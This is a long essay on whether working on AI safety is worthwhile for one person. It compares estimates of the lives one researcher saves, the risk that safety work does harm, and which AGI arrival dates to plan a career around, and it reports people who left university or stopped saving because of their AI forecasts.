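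The field has grown a lot since then, though nobody knows its exact size. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. One count for 2025 found about 1,100 people at 113 organisations, but counts like this miss people who work on safety elsewhere, such as in university departments. In April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* put the number at about 2,000, based on several conversations. Todd is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives the lowest figure, suggesting that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

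The table applies the formula to several possible sizes. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and leaves out future generations.

| People already in the field | Reduction in risk from one more | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 in a million | 400,000 |
| 1,100 | 16 in a million | 126,000 |
| 2,000 | 9 in a million | 69,000 |
| 3,500 | 5 in a million | 40,000 |
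| 10,000 | 2 in a million | 14,000 |

Someone who read the post when it came out and used its result today would probably overstate their own impact by a factor of three to ten. In the model, growth in the field from 350 people to 3,500 removes another 4 points of risk, but the next person to join then makes less difference.

### Typical and exceptional workers

The same post's second model assumes that people differ greatly in how much they achieve. In it, the 350 people in the field have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and the top tenth account for 90% of the effect. Workers lower the risk by an average of 286 in a million, but the median worker lowers it by 31 in a million. The average is higher than the figure for a worker at the 90th percentile (269) because a few people at the top achieve so much.

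The figure of 286 in a million is an average, with the same flaw as Taylor's table. The logarithmic model also implies that 350 people have removed about 10 percentage points of risk, but it puts the next person's impact at only 50 in a million. The estimates differ nearly sixfold because the first divides the total reduction among everyone in the field, while the second counts only what a newcomer adds.

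Both corrections can apply at once. If the field has 3,500 people and newcomers vary as much as in the second model, the median newcomer lowers the risk by about 0.5 in a million. That would still save about 4,300 lives on average, but it is only half the post's minimum estimate of one microdoom averted per additional professional.

So personal fit can matter more than the arrival date of AGI. The surveys' disagreement about dates changes the difference one person makes by a factor of only two or three, while in this model a worker at the 90th percentile achieves 19 times as much as one at the 10th. But the claim that a tenth of the people do 90% of the work is also an assumption, and a student has little way of knowing which group they would belong to.

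### A student's calculation

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to find a lower limit on that value. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting companies to give away the profits. Hazem estimated that an entrepreneur would have to give about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as one new safety researcher.

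The calculation has these main inputs:

- **Chance of an AI catastrophe:** 0.75%.
- **Benefit of research:** each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of whatever risk there is.
- **Amount of work:** 3.6 years between graduation and AGI. Beginners produce less, so this counts as 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
- **Replacement:** 30% of the work would not have happened without this person.
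- **People at stake:** 90 billion, including future generations.
- **Cost of saving a life by donating:** $4,000, which Hazem raises to about $5,400 because AGI might soon end poverty anyway, or kill the people the donation had saved.

Multiplying these inputs gives about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each. Hazem reports $13.6 million for the whole career, so the calculator must differ from the written description.

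The first input, 0.75%, was a mistake. Hazem attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's estimate in 2022 was 25%. Using 25% raises the result 33-fold, to about $170 million a year. Hazem couldn't remember where 0.75% had come from, warned that other inputs were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

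The calculation uses the low figure, but it is less conservative than it looks because more than 90% of the people it counts have not been born. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive reduces the result from $5.1 million a year to about $450,000. Hazem's total is based on one person making a difference of about 1 in 26 million, which is equivalent to saving about 300 people alive today.

Hazem was least confident about the benefit of research, which nobody has found a way to measure. Depending on that input, the whole field might be lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. The 5% comes from a reader's comment on Taylor's table. The reader suggested thinking in terms of doublings and used 5% to 10% per doubling as an example.

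Applied to Samotsvety's 25%, a 5% reduction per doubling is 1.25 percentage points. The logarithmic model gives almost the same result, 1.2 points per doubling, but both figures are guesses, so the match doesn't confirm either of them.

The replacement figure is also weakly supported. If an equally good applicant would have taken the job, the person who gets it adds nothing. Hazem doubts that there is always such an applicant, because applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Those figures seem to be evidence against Hazem's view, because when more people compete for each job, the runner-up is likely to be better and a newcomer easier to replace. They would support Hazem only if most of the extra applicants were unsuitable and employers still couldn't find enough good people.

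### Winning a race by a few hours

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* models two uncertain dates, the arrival of AGI and the discovery of a way to make it safe. In the model, everyone dies if AGI comes first and is unsafe by default. One person's work brings the safety discovery forward slightly, so it saves the world only if it changes which comes first.

Suppose a researcher makes her organisation 1% faster, and the organisation is responsible for 1% of the field's progress. The field then moves 0.01% faster, and after ten years the solution arrives about nine hours earlier than it would have. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that, without her, the solution would have come within the year after AGI, when it was too late. Nine hours is about a thousandth of a year, so the chance that her nine hours make the difference is 0.005%. If AGI has a 50% chance of being unsafe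 by default, her personal difference is 25 in a million. (All these figures are invented.)

If the organisation hadn't hired the researcher, it would probably have hired someone slightly worse. If that person would have been 90% as useful, the researcher brings the solution forward by less than an hour, and the difference she makes falls to 2.5 in a million.

The model's author calls its assumptions very strong and wrong. For example, it treats safety as either solved or unsolved, when partial progress might make a catastrophe less likely. It also assumes that progress towards AGI doesn't help safety research, although researchers can study dangerous behaviour more easily in more capable systems. The author wasn't sure whether more realistic assumptions would raise or lower the result.

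### How far apart the answers are

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from 2026, shows how sharply cautious assumptions lower the estimate. In its low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point over 20 years. Each saves about one life per year of work, slightly fewer than the 1.2 lives the author expects from giving £3,000 a year to effective charities. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5 percentage points over five years, and each saves a life every five minutes. Both cases use the average impact per researcher, so they probably overstate what a newcomer would add.

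The next table puts the estimates on one scale, again counting only people now alive.

| Estimate | Personal difference | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model, 350 people in the field | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle case | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Logarithmic model, 3,500 people in the field | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
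| Hazem, with a 25% risk | 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 |
| Median newcomer to a field of 3,500 | 1 in 2 million | 4,300 |
| Hazem, with a 0.75% risk | 1 in 26 million | 300 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

The highest estimate is 5,000 times the lowest. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* wrote that to estimate the chance that a year of safety research prevents a catastrophe, they would have to multiply about five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, and each number has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 170. If the estimate were 10,000 lives, the true number could then be 60 or 1.7 million.

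#### The optimiser's curse

Errors this large worsen the *optimiser's curse*, the tendency for the best-looking option to be an overestimated one.

Suppose someone compares ten careers, each of which would actually save 100 lives. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, the best-looking career will typically appear to save about 800 lives. If the estimates are as rough as the commenter's five-number product, it will appear to save about 11,000. This happens even if nobody is biased, because the career that looks best is the one whose impact was overestimated most.

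The optimizer's curse is worst when well-measured options are compared with poorly measured ones. Trials give a fairly good idea of how many lives a malaria charity saves, so its estimate can't be far too high. An estimate for AI safety research can be far too high, which makes it more likely to rank first by mistake. Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates would lower the figures for AI safety work, possibly by a lot, but it doesn't show that the work is worse than the alternatives.

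Publication may also bias these estimates. Taylor and Hazem both made their calculations while considering a career in AI safety. Someone who had never taken the idea seriously would have had little reason to build the spreadsheet, or to publish a disappointing answer. Hazem sensibly tried to counter this by choosing low inputs, but one of them was still wrong by a factor of 33, which happened to make the result too low.

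### Work that makes matters worse

None of these headline figures subtracts the chance of doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is making sure the impact is positive at all. He argued that even worthless research does harm because it takes up other people's attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, called this the biggest omission in the calculation. He believes much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He wouldn't advise anyone to start a career in the field unless they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. He thinks being able to explain this matters more than adjusting a spreadsheet's inputs.

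*When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research could do harm. The research often makes AI better at doing what people want, which makes companies more likely to deploy it. If safety is very hard, a system that seems safe enough to release may still be dangerous. The argument is weaker if failures come in degrees, because then any extra research makes them milder. The post also suggests that highly theoretical work adds more than experiments do, because nobody else would probably do it.

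In the race model, a researcher who brings the safety solution forward by nine hours makes no difference if she also brings AGI forward by nine hours, because the order of the two events stays the same. If she brings AGI forward by ten hours instead, she raises the risk.

Hazem proposed accounting for harm by assuming a 90% chance that safety research removes 10% of the risk per doubling, and a 10% chance that it adds 10%. Each doubling then removes 8% on average, which barely changes the case for the career. A reader mentioned less favourable assumptions from a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which a small safety project has a 70% chance of doing good if it has any effect. If good and bad effects are equally large, the harm cancels three-sevenths of the benefit.

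*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, by someone who had spent two years in the field, argues that nobody knows whether such work has a good effect. Its main example is Open Philanthropy's early grant of millions of dollars to OpenAI, which may have increased the danger by helping to build a leading AI company. The example is reasonable, although nobody can tell how AI would have developed without the grant. The author also worries that preventing extinction could cause enormous suffering if humanity survives and spreads factory farming through space.

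The essay recommends dividing effort among several causes. A commenter pointed out that this makes sense only if AI safety work is at least slightly good on average. Someone who has no idea whether it does more good than harm has no reason to give it even a small share. The author admitted to feeling this uncertain and had no answer to the objection. But the possibility of harm is a much better reason to choose projects carefully than to treat all safety work as equally likely to help or harm. For example, testing whether a model hides its mistakes seems less likely to speed up AI development than making a chatbot follow instructions better.

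### Donating instead

Hazem compares safety research with donations to global health charities to persuade people who care about global poverty but doubt the danger from AI. This is the wrong comparison for someone who already takes the danger seriously, because they could donate to AI safety instead. One reader thought that, on Hazem's assumptions, far less than $1 million a year given to AI safety would do more good than $5 million given to GiveWell's charities.

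Estimates for such donations are as uncertain as those for careers. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a paper, based on an older model, which found that saving one present-day life through AI safety spending costs between $16 and $12,000. Giving $50,000 a year would therefore save between about 4 and 3,100 lives annually. The same money would save about 12 lives at the $4,000 per life that Hazem uses for GiveWell's charities, so giving to AI safety could save 250 times as many lives or a third as many.

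*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* points out that donors can easily move their money when they learn something new, while specialists may find it hard to leave a field where they have built their reputation. It also warns that a new graduate may have little to give before AGI arrives, and that people who become rich may lose interest in giving their money away.

Whether a donor can replace a worker depends on what safety organisations lack. If an organisation has a good applicant but can't afford the salary, a donor who pays it makes the same difference as the person hired. If it has money but too few good applicants, or nobody to supervise them, another donation adds little. A high earner who would be an ordinary researcher may therefore do more good by staying in their job and donating. Someone who would be unusually good at the work, and better than any other applicant could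 be, probably can't achieve as much by donating.

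## Which arrival dates a career should be planned for

How much one person can change also depends on when AI arrives. A student who finishes a doctorate in 2031 can't use it if AI arrives in 2029. A policy adviser whom a minister already listens to might achieve more if AI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives later, because hardly anyone else would have had time to prepare. The *leverage* of an effort is how much good it does if AI arrives at a given time.

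Someone planning a career has to multiply the probability of each arrival date by their leverage, meaning how much good their work would do if AI arrived then. Suppose a person sees a 20% chance that AI arrives by 2030, and thinks a year of their work would do five times as much good in that case as it would if AI arrived later. Early arrival then adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected value of the work, and later arrival adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This person should give slightly more attention to early arrival, even though they think it is only a quarter as likely. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have argued far more about the probabilities than about the leverage.

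### Reasons to act as if AI comes soon

If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). At those rates, the AI safety field would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. In a model where the field's impact grows with the logarithm of its size, one more person in 2035 would make between a half and a sixth as much difference as one more person in 2027.

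Early arrival is probably more dangerous too. In their Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill expect AI to improve faster after an early arrival, which would leave companies and governments less time to react. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on weaker, trusted AIs to monitor it, and these plans work less well if each new model is far ahead of the last. But early arrival could be safer in one respect, because today's models pick up a good understanding of human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

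Delaney points out that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely have a particular reason to care about early dates, because most of the risk they see may come from early arrival. In an invented example, AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 75% chance of arriving late, with a 4% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 7.5 of the 10.5 percentage points of total risk.

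The conclusion reverses for someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Suppose a piece of work improves the odds of survival (the ratio of the probability of survival to the probability of catastrophe) by 1%. If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the work lowers it by about 0.25 percentage points. If the risk is 99%, the same work lowers it by only about 0.01 percentage points, so it would do more good in a world where AI arrives later and the risk is less extreme.

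Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the companies, techniques and politicians involved will be much the same as today's. Someone who prepares for an early date can usually make a new plan if advanced AI hasn't arrived by then, but they can't get back the years of preparation they would miss by planning for a date that turns out to be too late.

The most urgent appeal so far is *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026), published on 30 November. Rodriguez asked people working on problems such as global health and animal welfare to switch to AI safety and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If only a year is left and a career change takes three months, nine useful months remain, and waiting one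 month loses more than 10% of them. With five years left, a month's delay would lose less than 2%. Rodriguez believes there *might* be only a year left, so the average loss from waiting a month lies somewhere between those figures.

### Three dates compared

In their January 2026 note, Taylor and MacAskill compare the leverage of three dates for the full automation of AI research. They leave aside how likely each date is.

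| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A current American front-runner | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The world at the time | Much like today's, with no binding treaties on advanced AI | Used to AI at today's level or better | AI has long been part of ordinary life |

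In one model, the expected value of the future is P × V, where P is the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by AI and V is how good the future is if it does. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V, so preventing a takeover does less good if the survivors then fall under a permanent dictatorship. Work that raises V, such as making coups harder, helps only if AI doesn't take over.

To compare V on the three dates, each author estimated the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future, assuming no AI takeover. They multiplied four probabilities, each given that the conditions above it hold. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

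| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power lies with people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and reconciles its members' values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
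| **All four** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.043 |

By these estimates, the future is worth about 30% more on the 2035 date than on the 2027 date according to Taylor, and about 50% more according to MacAskill. MacAskill thinks a nearly ideal future four or five times less likely than Taylor does on both dates, but that hardly affects the comparison between them. The 2045 date does worse than 2035 mainly because China is more likely to lead by then, and both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance at about 50%. (The note gives Taylor's 2045 result as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. The correction shrinks 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

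Taylor and MacAskill say that extreme concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of an early date. In their own figures, however, the rows about values and reflection account for more of the gap. This may be partly because a world run by 100 people meets the criterion in the first row and scores lower only in the third.

Someone who wants to prevent a takeover should therefore concentrate on the early date only if their work would reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more in that case, for example by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1. Taylor and MacAskill think this is plausible for researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because an earlier arrival would leave too little time to hire and train people, and few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars. If progress is slower, donors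 might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend dates around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives that late.

The authors put little trust in their numbers. They had expected later dates to look better, and they think a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have ranked the earliest date first. They consider the P × V framework more important than the results, which seems right. A difference of 30% to 50% is small compared with the disagreement about probabilities, which the note doesn't cover. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should usually plan for 2027, even if the future would be worth 50% more if AI arrived on the later date.

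One of the note's arguments for planning for later dates is that the field will be larger by then and able to do more. That is a reason for a movement to plan further ahead, but not for one person deciding whether to join it.

### Broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks people shouldn't pick a date. In *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that because well-informed people disagree so much, a narrow forecast would require being nearly certain that most of them are wrong.

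Even forecasters with early medians spread their probability widely. Ord divides a forecast that Kokotajlo had made by early 2026 into American presidential terms. Under that forecast, AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work had a 28% chance of arriving during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast.

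Ord expects the world to look very different if advanced AI comes late. By 2035, the leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt, China might make the best chips, and unemployment could be above 10%. People who warned about AI might have lost credibility because what they warned about had not happened. He therefore advises people worried about AI risk to rely less on plans that fit today's politics, to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in power, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

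Ord also defends slow projects, such as the five-year book that keeps 80% of its value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can lose a fifth of its value and still be the best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, but most new organisations never grow like that, so it is not a typical slow project.

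Ord accepts that preparing for early dates has extra leverage, and he thinks governments and universities should do much more of it. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against an early date and started betting on it.

### The case for early dates even so

One reader agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought most people should focus on early dates. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. On those odds, a book that takes five years to write would lose half its value. The reader also argued that aiming too early wastes less work than aiming too late, because work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes later.

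Another reader doubted that acting on early dates does so little harm. AI companies have argued that careful people should lead the development of powerful AI because it may come soon, and have then pushed the technology forward. Someone who joins one of these companies for that reason could help make AI arrive as early as they feared.

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving uses a master's degree in public policy to show how much leverage can matter. The student would enrol in January 2027, finish in December 2028, and then have 40% more impact in each year of work until the end of 2036. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student could work for seven years without the degree or for five years with it at 1.4 times the impact, which is also equivalent to seven years of ordinary work.

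Levin then replaces the single date with a forecast of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, using estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for the share of those decisions made in each period. In this forecast, many of them come after AI can do its own research. Finally, Levin weights each period by leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
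|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the degree wins narrowly. The student misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 from the next two periods, compared with 60 for someone who starts work at once. With leverage, the degree yields 60 and immediate work yields 87. (The degree makes no difference after 2036, so that row drops out.)

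Levin's conclusion depends almost entirely on the leverage figure of 3 in the first row. Levin adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and admits that it may be completely wrong. But the degree becomes the worse choice once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. A figure above 1.2 is much easier to defend than 3, so the argument against this degree is stronger than its inputs suggest. A degree that doubled a person's impact would be the better choice unless the early leverage was above 3.

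### A break-even rule for training

A simple rule gives a first answer for any course. Suppose someone could do work worth 1 unit now, or spend k years training and then do work worth *m* units, which comes to nothing if AI arrives first. Training pays if:

*m* × (chance that AI arrives after k years) > 1

The safety leaders' median forecast implies about a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives after a degree ending in 2033, so the degree has to double the student's impact to be worthwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, so the chance by 2033 is lower still. By their estimates, the degree is worthwhile if it raises the student's impact by 25%, and perhaps by less.

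| Whose forecast | Training ends | Chance AI arrives later | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2033 | Over 80% | Under 1.25 |
| Ord | In five years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Safety leaders | 2033 | 50% | 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% | 1.5 to 2.9 |

The last row shows that, on the newest and most alarming forecasts, even a course of about one year needs a large benefit to justify it. Those forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The rows also use different definitions of AI. The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs, so AI could make desk skills obsolete before it meets that definition. The multiplier would then have to be above 2.

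The rule treats a person's impact as if it all came at once, although people who start work now gain more years of work. In Levin's example, AI is certain to arrive after seven years. Under the rule, any two-year degree with a multiplier above 1 would be worthwhile, but the degree cuts the working years from seven to five, so the multiplier must actually exceed 1.4. For work whose impact builds up year by year, the rule is correct if the chance of AI arriving in the next year stays constant for as long as it hasn't arrived. A graduate then has as many useful years ahead, on average, as at the start of the course (leaving retirement aside). The rule is too lenient if AI's arrival date is nearly certain, and too strict if that yearly chance falls over time, as it does in many forecasts.

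It also leaves out leverage. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives during the training and work has *L* times as much leverage in that case, the multiplier has to exceed:

1 + *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With Levin's leverage of 3, the required multiplier is 4 instead of 2 under the safety leaders' median, and up to 1.75 instead of 1.25 under the expert panel's figures. The choice of leverage can therefore matter as much as the choice between two very different forecasts.

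The rule also leaves out some considerations that favour training. A student can leave if AI starts to look close, can do useful research during the course, and may find that the skills still matter after AI arrives. The degree may also bring a higher salary or be enjoyable, which the rule ignores because it counts only impact on other people. But people learn at work too, so the multiplier should compare a graduate with the same person after k years in a job, not with a beginner.

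### Advice by career stage

The amount by which preparation multiplies the good a person can do varies far more between people than the forecasts do, so two people with the same timeline can need opposite plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives within five years, and that preparation is wasted if it does. A senior official who could do 10 units of good now, or 12 after five more years of preparation, should act now, because waiting is worth only 6 on average. A first-year student who could do 1 unit now, or 5 after training, should train, because that is worth 2.5 on average.

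Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice in an interview that Qureshi dates to 7 May 2026, and described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, the current approach reaches its limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

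Todd advises established people to focus on the fastest scenario, because they have less to gain from further preparation. He thinks younger people should usually aim for the middle one. Someone who has just started college might not graduate by 2029, and a person who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

With a multiplier of 10, preparation is the better choice under the break-even rule unless the chance of AI arriving first is above 90%, or above 75% with Levin's leverage. But Todd's comparison is with someone who reached an influential position, and most people who enter government never do. A student would do better to use the average result of ten years' work there, which is probably much lower.

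Todd suggests that the average person plan for a date a little later than the fastest scenario, when their growing ability to help stops outweighing their falling leverage. Another year of preparation is worthwhile as long as ability grows faster than the combined fall in leverage and in the chance that AI has not yet arrived. If ability grows by 40% in a year and leverage falls by 20%, a year's preparation multiplies a person's impact by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. A 10% chance that AI arrives during the year reduces that to 1.01, so the person should stop preparing at about that point.

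Todd thinks many people can move into the field within months. They can take a short course, ask people at organisations they admire how someone with their skills could help, and apply widely while producing work to show employers. Not all the jobs are technical, and organisations told 80,000 Hours they were short of people for operations and communications. Competition is strong, and Todd advises applicants who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, or to help from their current job by donating or building political support.

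Rodriguez also works for 80,000 Hours, but her appeal six months later is far more insistent. For experienced people, it is compatible with Todd's advice, because he had already told them to concentrate on the fastest scenario. Her advice is weaker for a first-year student, who may have little to offer within nine months. Rodriguez acknowledges that AI safety organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and that many who look into switching give up when they see how much effort it takes.

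Todd also considers whether the skills people train for will keep their value. AI can read medical scans, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and the United States has more radiologists than before, earning about $500,000 a year. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that the total number of tellers grew for another 20 years, until customers moved to online banking. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Todd advises a student who could become a consultant not to retrain as a plumber, because consultants still earn much more and the gap could take a long time to close. He suggests that the student look instead for office work that depends on social skills, management or messy judgement. Someone already torn between college and a trade has more reason than before to choose the trade.

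Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, supports training for a different reason. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to AI researchers in July, he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He accepts that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years have some reason to make money as fast as possible. But he expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he concludes that there has never been a better time to build skills that complement it.

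### Plans that work on any date

A person who can't settle on a forecast could look for work that is useful whenever AI arrives. One campaigner for a pause in AI development argued that a strategy that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. The campaigner had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They had treated the median forecast date as a deadline and forgotten that a project can do good before it is finished.

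Someone replied that better forecasts are still valuable, partly because they persuade governments and other outsiders to take AI seriously. The campaigner doubted this because people can quibble over dates and avoid the main point.

Delaney gives American government policy as an example of work that matters on almost any timeline. Influencing policy inside AI companies can have an effect very soon, while building a movement takes years. But a plan that is useful whenever AI arrives isn't necessarily the best one. A project worth 3 units whenever AI arrives does less good on average than one worth 10 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, as long as the chance of late arrival is above 30%. A plan that works on any timeline is most valuable when a person has no idea of the probabilities or would find it hard to change course.

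For people who want a single date to plan around, Delaney suggests the year by which they see a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. For the safety leaders, whose median answers were 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for 50%, that would be about 2031. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and thinks people should specialise even if they agree on the probabilities. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts would prepare for very early dates, and secondary-school pupils for later ones. Ord likewise wants the community as a whole to cover the full range of dates. A student who expects advanced AI in 2030 can therefore reasonably prepare for 2038 if plenty of better-placed people are already preparing for the earlier date.

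## What people have done about savings, degrees and children

Some people have acted on their forecasts. A few students have left university, some AI researchers have stopped paying into long-term savings, and at least one well-known forecaster has decided against a second child. These stories come from press interviews and online discussions. Journalists look for people who have done something dramatic, and people who change nothing seldom write about it, so the stories can't show how common such choices are.

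### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer was studying maths and computer science at Columbia when he decided to take a gap year in the autumn of 2022. By May 2023, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, he didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help and the job still existed. He was spending part of the year at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. A colleague there had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

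Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes in 2025 why she had left: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She too went to work at the Center for AI Safety, as a technical writer, and has no plans to return to MIT. All three students went to work at the same small organisation, so their stories are poor evidence about students in general.

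Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, made an economic case for leaving college early, although he had already graduated. He argued that if automation is going to end your career by 2030, each year at college is a year lost from an already short career. He expected AGI in about four years and full automation of the economy in five or six. On that timeline, a student who began a four-year degree in 2025 would get a year or two of paid work after it. Leaving early helps only if the student can find worthwhile work without the degree. Clymer and Blair did, but most students couldn't count on that.

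Many more students have stayed and changed direction. In June and July 2026, Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans in higher education for the software company Superhuman. According to Scripps News' *College students fear AI 'job apocalypse'*, 22% had changed their major or concentration because of worries about the job market, and 12% had adjusted their career path. About a third said they were studying for a degree specifically to escape a "job apocalypse". The survey covered only people still enrolled, so it can't show how many left.

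Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing in the spring of 2026. She told the Los Angeles Times that AI could easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning (*College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors*, 2026). She kept analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's degree in it, so she has given up very little if she has misjudged the market.

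### Spending more and saving less

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in 2023 that he was not putting money into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension. He objected to locking savings away because he thought the long-run chance of a catastrophe was substantial, and he wanted money he could reach quickly in a war or other disaster involving AI.

Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, were not saving for their children's college. The children were then eight and six, and the couple were not saving because they expected AI to become smarter than most people. The money they would have saved helped pay for a very expensive extra holiday. Sharon, who had always been careful with money, said most people looked at the couple as if they were crazy.

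*How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* mostly describes smaller changes. One contributor had lived very frugally for years to retire early, but now spent more. Another was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand, but still wanted to build up savings before trying to help with AI safety, because giving up on saving first would have made them anxious. A third kept money in a broad index fund in case AI goes well but governments pay people little or nothing and money still matters.

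Some business leaders tell the public not to bother saving. Elon Musk said that AI will create such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). When a mother asked Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, whether to save for college for her four- and five-year-olds, he answered "Probably not" (Prior, 2026, *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*).

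Not many people seem to be following Musk's advice. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* describes a Business Insider poll in which about 94% of some 200 newsletter readers said they would keep saving. The respondents were a small group of volunteers who read financial news, so the poll is weak evidence of what people in general are doing.

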